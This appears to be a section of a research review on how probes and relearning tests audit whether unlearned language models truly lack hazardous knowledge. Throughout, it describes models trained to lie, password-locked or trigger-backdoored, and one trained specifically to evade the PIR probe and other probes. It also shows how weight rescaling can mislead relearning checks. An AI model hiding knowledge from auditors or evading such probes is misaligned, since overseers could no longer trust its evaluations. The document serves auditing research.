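### How sensitive readouts are

To measure a readout's sensitivity, one can run it on models that certainly know the answers but hide them. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, did this with a readout called PIR (Probe of Internal Recognition). The idea comes from a forensic test in which an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one. PIR uses the activation $x_{q,j}$ at the last token of each answer option $j$ to a question $q$. From a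 set $K$ of questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to lie, Dingeto computes the average difference between the correct option $c$ and the wrong ones:

$$w = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{q \in K}\Big(x_{q,c} - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq c} x_{q,j}\Big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of options. For a new question, PIR picks the option whose activation has the largest component along $w$. The baseline is PIR's accuracy on questions the model doesn't know.

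| Model | Treatment | PIR accuracy | Accuracy on unknown questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models from five families | Prompt that tells the model to lie | 70–87% | 28–40% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Training to answer wrongly without a trigger | 85% | 30% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Password lock | 93% | About 30% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Circuit breaking | 90% | About 30% |
| Gemma-2-9B | RMU | 39% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RMU | 36% | 35% |
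| Qwen2.5-7B | NPO | 38% | 35% |

PIR finds most answers that a model hides by lying or through circuit breaking, but almost none after RMU. Dingeto counts RMU as erasure, which the paper defines as a loss that no prompt, password or trigger can reverse. RMU doesn't meet that definition, because Łucki and colleagues recovered many of an RMU model's answers by adding text to prompts. Their model was a version of Zephyr-7B, and PIR's accuracy on an RMU version of Zephyr had fallen from 91% to 46%. The low scores after RMU are therefore better evidence that PIR misses knowledge than that the knowledge is gone. Dingeto also reports that the readout scored 75% on a positive control, but that shows only that the readout works on intact activations.

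Small technical choices can also produce a false null. On Gemma-3, a few very large numbers dominate the activations, and PIR scored only 39% until Dingeto rescaled every number to a standard spread, which raised the score to 74%. On Gemma-2-9B, using the first token of each option instead of the last lowered the score from 85% to 53%. The signal peaked at layer 24 of 43 and had mostly disappeared by the last layers.

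In November 2026, Peleg and colleagues proposed activation fragmentation, the method that compares activations on questions with those on anonymised versions. To measure how well the resulting difference vectors agree, they sort them into ten batches and average each batch into a direction $\hat d_b$ of length 1. One of their measures is the mean squared distance between these directions:

$$D = \operatorname{mean}_{b \neq b'} \lVert \hat d_b - \hat d_{b'} \rVert^2$$

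$D$ is 0 if all ten directions agree and 2 if they are at right angles to one another. On average, it was 1.2 higher for TOFU's invented authors than for Harry Potter. Peleg and colleagues relied on invented authors because, in their words, there is "no true oracle for parametric knowledge".

Telling Harry Potter from invented authors is much easier than telling suppressed knowledge from missing knowledge, so Peleg and colleagues also applied five unlearning methods to three models and then tried to recover the knowledge with attacks. If scattered directions indicated ignorance, every attack should have recovered less from models with more scatter. Attacks that put examples in the prompt did recover less (rank correlation −0.51), but they recovered almost nothing from any model, so there was little variation to predict. On related measures of scatter, attacks that search for adversarial text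 and attacks that steer the activations recovered more from models with more scatter (+0.45 and +0.48). Peleg and colleagues suggest that scattered activations offer these attacks more directions to exploit, but haven't tested this. Measuring scatter may help detect crude suppression, but a high value is not good evidence of ignorance.

### Prompts that miss the knowledge

A readout depends on the activations that a particular prompt produces. *Knowing Without Naming* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models by giving them definitions and asking for the matching words. When a model had failed 21 times on a word, the researchers added its first letter to the prompt. In English, the success rate with the letter was 50 percentage points higher than in another 20 attempts without it. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, answered "isolationism" 21 times when the correct word was "unilateralism",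 then got it right in all 20 samples when the prompt included the first letter, "u".

The letter might have helped the models search for a word that fits, as well as remember the right one. Xia and colleagues can't fully separate the two, although first letters almost never drew out invented words. They also point out that repeated failure proves little, because after $n$ failures in a row, a success rate of up to about $3/n$ is still plausible, which is 14% for 21 attempts.

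These tests measured output, so a probe might have found the missing words without the hint. But the prompt also affected probe results on the ELM model, where irrelevant filler text made the answers readable.

In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) measured how much a probe's score reflects the model. The probes were meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and were built from 36 pairs of prompts that framed the same tasks in different ways. Differences between the four Qwen2.5 models tested accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in scores. Scores rose with model size for one pair of prompts (a correlation of 0.94) and fell for another (−0.82).

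More test items would hardly have helped. Noël estimates that the reliability of a comparison of these models, on a scale from 0 to 1, would be 0.02 with unlimited items and 0.54 with unlimited prompts. Probes on WMDP-Bio are probably more stable, because the answer to a biology question is a much less vague concept than recognising a test. Still, a null result from a single wording of the questions could be due to that wording, and a standard error based only on the number of questions does not account for this.

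### Facts in the weights that never become readable

*Physics of Language Models* (2023) reports that a model can memorise its training text without storing the facts in a form that a linear probe can read at the subject's name. Facts became readable there only when the training text stated them in varied ways. Without that variety, it was also very hard to get the model to answer questions about them, even after further training. A well-known property of a virus appears in many wordings, but a detail from a single paper may not, so a probe could miss that detail even if the model has memorised the paper.

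This failure is probably less dangerous than the one in RMU models, where a little unrelated fine-tuning makes the facts available for any question. A fact that a model can repeat only as part of a memorised passage is of limited use to someone who doesn't already have the passage.

Deeb and Roger conclude that linear probes are too weak to detect information in the weights, and give RMU as their example. A more powerful probe on the same activations wouldn't help with RMU, so researchers have to change the prompt, the activations or the weights and see whether the answers come back.

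### A model trained to evade PIR

Dingeto also trained Gemma-2-9B to defeat PIR. The model had to answer correctly when the prompt contained a trigger, and otherwise answer wrongly and show no sign of recognising the correct option. It still got 71% right with the trigger. Without the trigger, PIR scored 34%, compared with 31% on questions the model did not know. A stronger linear probe and a nonlinear probe on several layers also failed, although the training had not targeted them. PARS, which penalises activations that a trained decoder can read, raises the same concern that a null result may not mean the model lacks the knowledge.

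Without the trigger, the model answered only 11% of the questions correctly. A model can't avoid the correct option that consistently without some knowledge of which one it is. A score well below the 25% expected from random guessing is therefore a warning sign that the model still has the knowledge. A model trained to imitate random guessing would not score this low, so it helps to know how the developer trained it.

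### What WMDP-Bio leaves out

A null result on WMDP-Bio applies to the kind of knowledge its 1,273 questions test. When Dingeto used RMU to remove only cybersecurity knowledge, PIR's accuracy fell to 34% on cybersecurity but only to 68% on biology and 51% on chemistry. So a model can give a null result on one hazardous subject while its knowledge of another remains readable.

WMDP-Bio is also a poor measure of practical skill. Someone trying to grow a pathogen may need help working out why an experiment failed, which takes more than recalling a fact. Deeb and Roger exclude skills such as coding from their test because it is hard to divide a skill into independent parts. A probe for answer letters has a similar limitation. Li and colleagues checked WMDP against private, more sensitive questions, but they tested only output, so their results don't show that a null readout would carry over to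 more dangerous knowledge.

### The score to expect from an ignorant model

A model without hazardous knowledge can still use shortcuts to answer questions, and filtered language models score about 40% on the full WMDP-Bio. In *LUMOS*, Ye and colleagues measured probe scores on facts that models could not have learned. They tested three sizes of OLMo 2, whose training data is public, on news events from after its release. They kept only questions that none of the three models answered correctly in 11 written attempts.

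Linear probes scored between 71% and 83% on facts from the training data and between 51% and 64% on later events. With five worked examples in the prompt, the scores on later events ranged from 49% to 70%. The score that indicates ignorance therefore depends on the model, the questions and the prompt, and has to be measured in each case.

A filtered model's score can be too high a baseline for ignorance in an unlearned model. If unlearning has disrupted the activations so much that the model can no longer use shortcuts, its score without the knowledge may be close to 25%. A score of 35% would then be a sign of surviving knowledge, even if a filtered model scores 40%.

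Probe results also need to be compared with the model's own output scores. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered yes every time. A linear probe ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time. The difference between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" did so 89% of the time, so the output scores already carried much of the information the probe found. Moving the threshold between the two answers raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%.

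A model that strongly favours one letter could score 25% on WMDP-Bio even if it knows the answers. Subtracting each letter's average score across all questions before picking the highest would check for this without access to the activations.

### Sampling error and equivalence testing

A probe trained on half of WMDP-Bio leaves about 637 questions for testing. If it guesses, the standard error of its score is

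$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{637}} \approx 1.7 \text{ percentage points}$$

Even a score of exactly 25% can't exclude a true accuracy about three points higher. To see how much knowledge that could be, let $k$ be the share of questions whose answers the model holds and $s$ the share of those that the readout finds. If the readout guesses the rest, its expected accuracy is

$$A = \tfrac14 + \tfrac34\,s\,k$$

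An excess of three points means that $sk$ is 4%. If the readout finds every answer the model contains, the model contains at most 4% of the answers. If it finds only one in ten, the model could contain 40%. By the same formula, the original Zephyr's score of 64.4% corresponds to containing 53%, so a null result from an insensitive readout is compatible with the model having kept most of its knowledge.

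A test can fail to find a significant difference from 25% even when one exists. An equivalence test instead requires the researcher to choose a margin $\delta$, the largest excess that would be harmless, and then show that the true difference lies between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$. The usual method is two one-sided tests at the 5% level, which is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval is inside the margin.

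With 637 questions, that interval extends 2.8 points to either side of the score. A probe that guesses at random would pass about 80% of the time with a five-point margin, but only about 8% of the time with a three-point margin. Comparing the probe with a filtered model's measured score instead of a fixed 25% adds that model's sampling error. If both scores are near 25% and their errors are independent, the pass rate at a five-point margin drops to about a third. Getting back to 80% would take twice as many questions, or a paired analysis if the two models tend to get the same questions right.

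Dingeto ran an equivalence test on the RMU result and found that the gap was within a small margin of zero, but did not specify the margin's size. The sample was not large. The 95% interval is 30% to 49% for PIR's score of 39%, and 28% to 41% for the score of 35% on unknown questions. If these errors are independent, the true gap could be as large as 14 points. It was 50 points before unlearning, so more than a quarter of the signal could have survived.

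### Choosing control models

| Control | What it shows | Result that would undermine a null |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | The score without the knowledge | It scores clearly lower than the tested model |
| Its unfiltered twin | Whether the readout detects the knowledge at all | It scores no higher than the filtered model |
| Untrained model | What the probe gets from the wording and the training labels | It scores as high as the unfiltered twin |
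| Harmless topic, in the tested model | Whether the readout works on this model's activations | The readout finds nothing there either |
| Model that hides the knowledge | Whether the readout detects suppression | The readout finds nothing there either |

A filtered model and its twin provide a natural scale. If $A$ is the tested model's score, one can compute

$$R = \frac{A - A_{\text{filtered}}}{A_{\text{twin}} - A_{\text{filtered}}}$$

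which is 0 for a model that scores like the filtered one and 1 for a model that scores like the twin. Judged by output, the Deep Ignorance twins are about 13 points apart on WMDP-Bio. If a readout showed the same gap, 637 questions would still be too few to distinguish an $R$ of zero from an $R$ of a third.

Ideally, all the models would share an architecture. One could apply RMU or NPO to a copy of the unfiltered twin, then run the same readout on the unlearned copy, the original twin and the filtered model. Differences in size, vocabulary or skill at multiple choice would then have little effect on the comparison.

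An untrained model is most useful for probes that can learn a lot from their labels, such as the virulence probe on Evo 2.

Running the readout on a harmless topic shows whether it works on that model. Villuri and colleagues instead used an easier version of the same task. They described an ant's moves on a grid and asked whether a stated final position was correct. For short paths, the probe ranked a true position above a false one 70% of the time, compared with 59% for the model's own scores. For long paths, the figures were 58% and 54%. Because the probe worked on short paths, its weak result on long ones is decent evidence that the model had not tracked the ant's position in those cases.

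The unfiltered twin's knowledge isn't suppressed, so it can't be used to test whether a readout detects suppressed knowledge. That test needs a model with suppressed knowledge, such as a password-locked model or the one in which Deeb and Roger planted random birthdays in the early layers. An RMU model is a harder test and is already available. If a readout finds nothing in an RMU model, it can't rule out RMU-style suppression in another model.

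### How far a null should shift the odds

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a null on the odds that a model is ignorant rather than suppressing what it knows:

$$\frac{P(\text{ignorant} \mid \text{null})}{P(\text{suppressed} \mid \text{null})} = \frac{P(\text{ignorant})}{P(\text{suppressed})} \times \frac{P(\text{null} \mid \text{ignorant})}{P(\text{null} \mid \text{suppressed})}$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that an ignorant model gives a null result 95% of the time. If a suppressed model gives one 60% of the time, a null result multiplies the odds of ignorance by about 1.6, raising a 50% chance to 61%. If a suppressed model gives one 5% of the time, a null result multiplies the odds by 19, raising a 50% chance to 95%.

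| Chance of ignorance before the test | After a null, if 60% of suppressed models give one | After a null, if 5% do |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 68% |
| 50% | 61% | 95% |
| 90% | 93% | 99% |

Training records determine the starting probability that a model is ignorant. An unlearned model saw the hazardous documents and could answer many of the questions before unlearning, so 10% might be reasonable. If a developer can show that the documents never entered the training data, the starting probability might be 90%. The same null result from the weaker readout raises these probabilities to 15% and 93%, and nearly all of the difference between the two models comes from the records.

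Records have gaps too. Ye and colleagues searched OLMo 2's training data for exact names, which would miss a fact stated in other words. Unlike a readout, though, a good record can rule out most of the ways a model could have learned something.

The hardest number to estimate is the chance of a null from a suppressed model, because it depends on how the suppression works. For PIR, it is low if the model is lying and close to 100% after RMU. Suppose an auditor thinks these two kinds of suppression are equally likely and expects a null 5% of the time for lying and 95% of the time after RMU. The average is 50%, so a null raises the probability that the model is ignorant from 50% to only 66%, even though PIR detects lying almost perfectly.

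A second readout helps only if it fails for different reasons than the first. If two independent readouts each miss 60% of suppressed models, null results from both would raise the probability that a model is ignorant from 50% to 71%. If the same thing makes both miss, the second adds nothing. RMU defeats both the logit lens and linear probes, so null results from both should count as little more than a null result from one.

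### Relearning speed

If readouts can't show whether a model lacks the knowledge, measuring how fast the knowledge returns under fine-tuning might. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested this in a case where they knew what each model had learned. They trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and an ignorant model of the same design on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the ignorant model's output on both languages until their outputs were almost indistinguishable.

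When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the bilingual and ignorant models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster at every learning rate they tried. A third model, which started from random weights and learned to copy the same outputs, relearned at about the ignorant model's pace. The same happened with arithmetic, where the missing skills were multiplication and division.

A model can match an ignorant one almost perfectly in its output and still retain something that speeds up relearning. The logit lens at the last layer is the model's output, so it would not detect what was retained. A probe on earlier layers might detect it, and these models would be a good test of the probe's sensitivity. However, Korean and multiplication are broad skills, and a few hundred facts about pathogens might leave a weaker trace.

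The third model also suggests a cheaper control for developers who can't afford to train a filtered model. Lee and colleagues trained randomly initialized models to copy unlearned ones, and some of the copies resisted relearning nearly as well as filtered models did. Copying worked less well when the unlearning had been poor, because the copy could then learn some of the unwanted skill from the unlearned model.

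### Rescaling the Deep Ignorance models

Relearning speed has its own problem, which Rosati and colleagues demonstrated on the Deep Ignorance models in October 2026. They used the same rescaling as in their BERT experiment, multiplying the query weights of every attention head by a number $\alpha$ and dividing the key weights by it. The product of a query vector and a key vector doesn't change:

$$(\alpha q)\cdot(k/\alpha) = q \cdot k$$

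Each head therefore adds the same vector to the residual stream as before, and the activations in every layer stay the same, so the logit lens, the tuned lens and any probe on the residual stream give the same results. Rosati and colleagues confirmed that the models' output scores changed by no more than rounding error. They didn't report a separate check on the intermediate layers of these models, but the algebra guarantees that the activations there are unchanged too.

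The rescaling does change fine-tuning. With plain gradient descent, it has the same effect as dividing the query weights' learning rate by $\alpha^2$ and multiplying the key weights' learning rate by $\alpha^2$. At $\alpha = 8$, the effective learning rate is 64 times lower for the query weights and 64 times higher for the key weights. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned each model three times, for 293 updates on 1,173 WMDP-Bio questions, and tested it on the other 100.

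| Model | $\alpha$ | Median updates to reach 60% on training questions | Final score, training questions | Final score, test questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Strong filter | 1 | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Strong filter | 8 | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rescaling the weights made the filtered model learn as fast as its unfiltered twin, and made the twin learn more slowly than the filtered model. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance O'Brien and colleagues reported is an artefact of how the weights are scaled, and that filtering may add little or no resistance.

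That goes too far. Rosati and colleagues argue that a guarantee of resistance has to hold for the fastest version of a model that an attacker can reach. By that standard, the two models should be compared at their fastest, but speedups were tried only on the filtered one. The unfiltered model at $\alpha = 8$ might be faster still. With 100 test questions, each final score has a standard error of about five points, so the six-point gap between the unfiltered model and the rescaled filtered one is inconclusive.

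The fine-tuning also used benchmark questions, from which a model can learn shortcuts. The unscaled filtered model ended at 45.3%, about the score you would get on the full benchmark by always picking the longest option. The attack by O'Brien and colleagues was much longer and used papers instead of questions.

The experiment confirms the BERT result on much larger models. Slow relearning is therefore another kind of null result and needs its own controls. Deeb and Roger note that relearning time is informative only when compared with that of a model that never had the knowledge. They also tested RepNoise, which is designed to make fine-tuning harder, and recovered the accuracy of the fine-tuned original by searching widely enough over learning rates and training lengths.

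The facts a model recovers are much stronger evidence of retained knowledge than how fast it learns, because rescaling the weights can't add a fact to them. For the Deep Ignorance models, one could fine-tune the filtered and unfiltered models on harmless text, each with its weights scaled so that it learns fastest, and compare how many hazardous facts each can then state without multiple-choice options.
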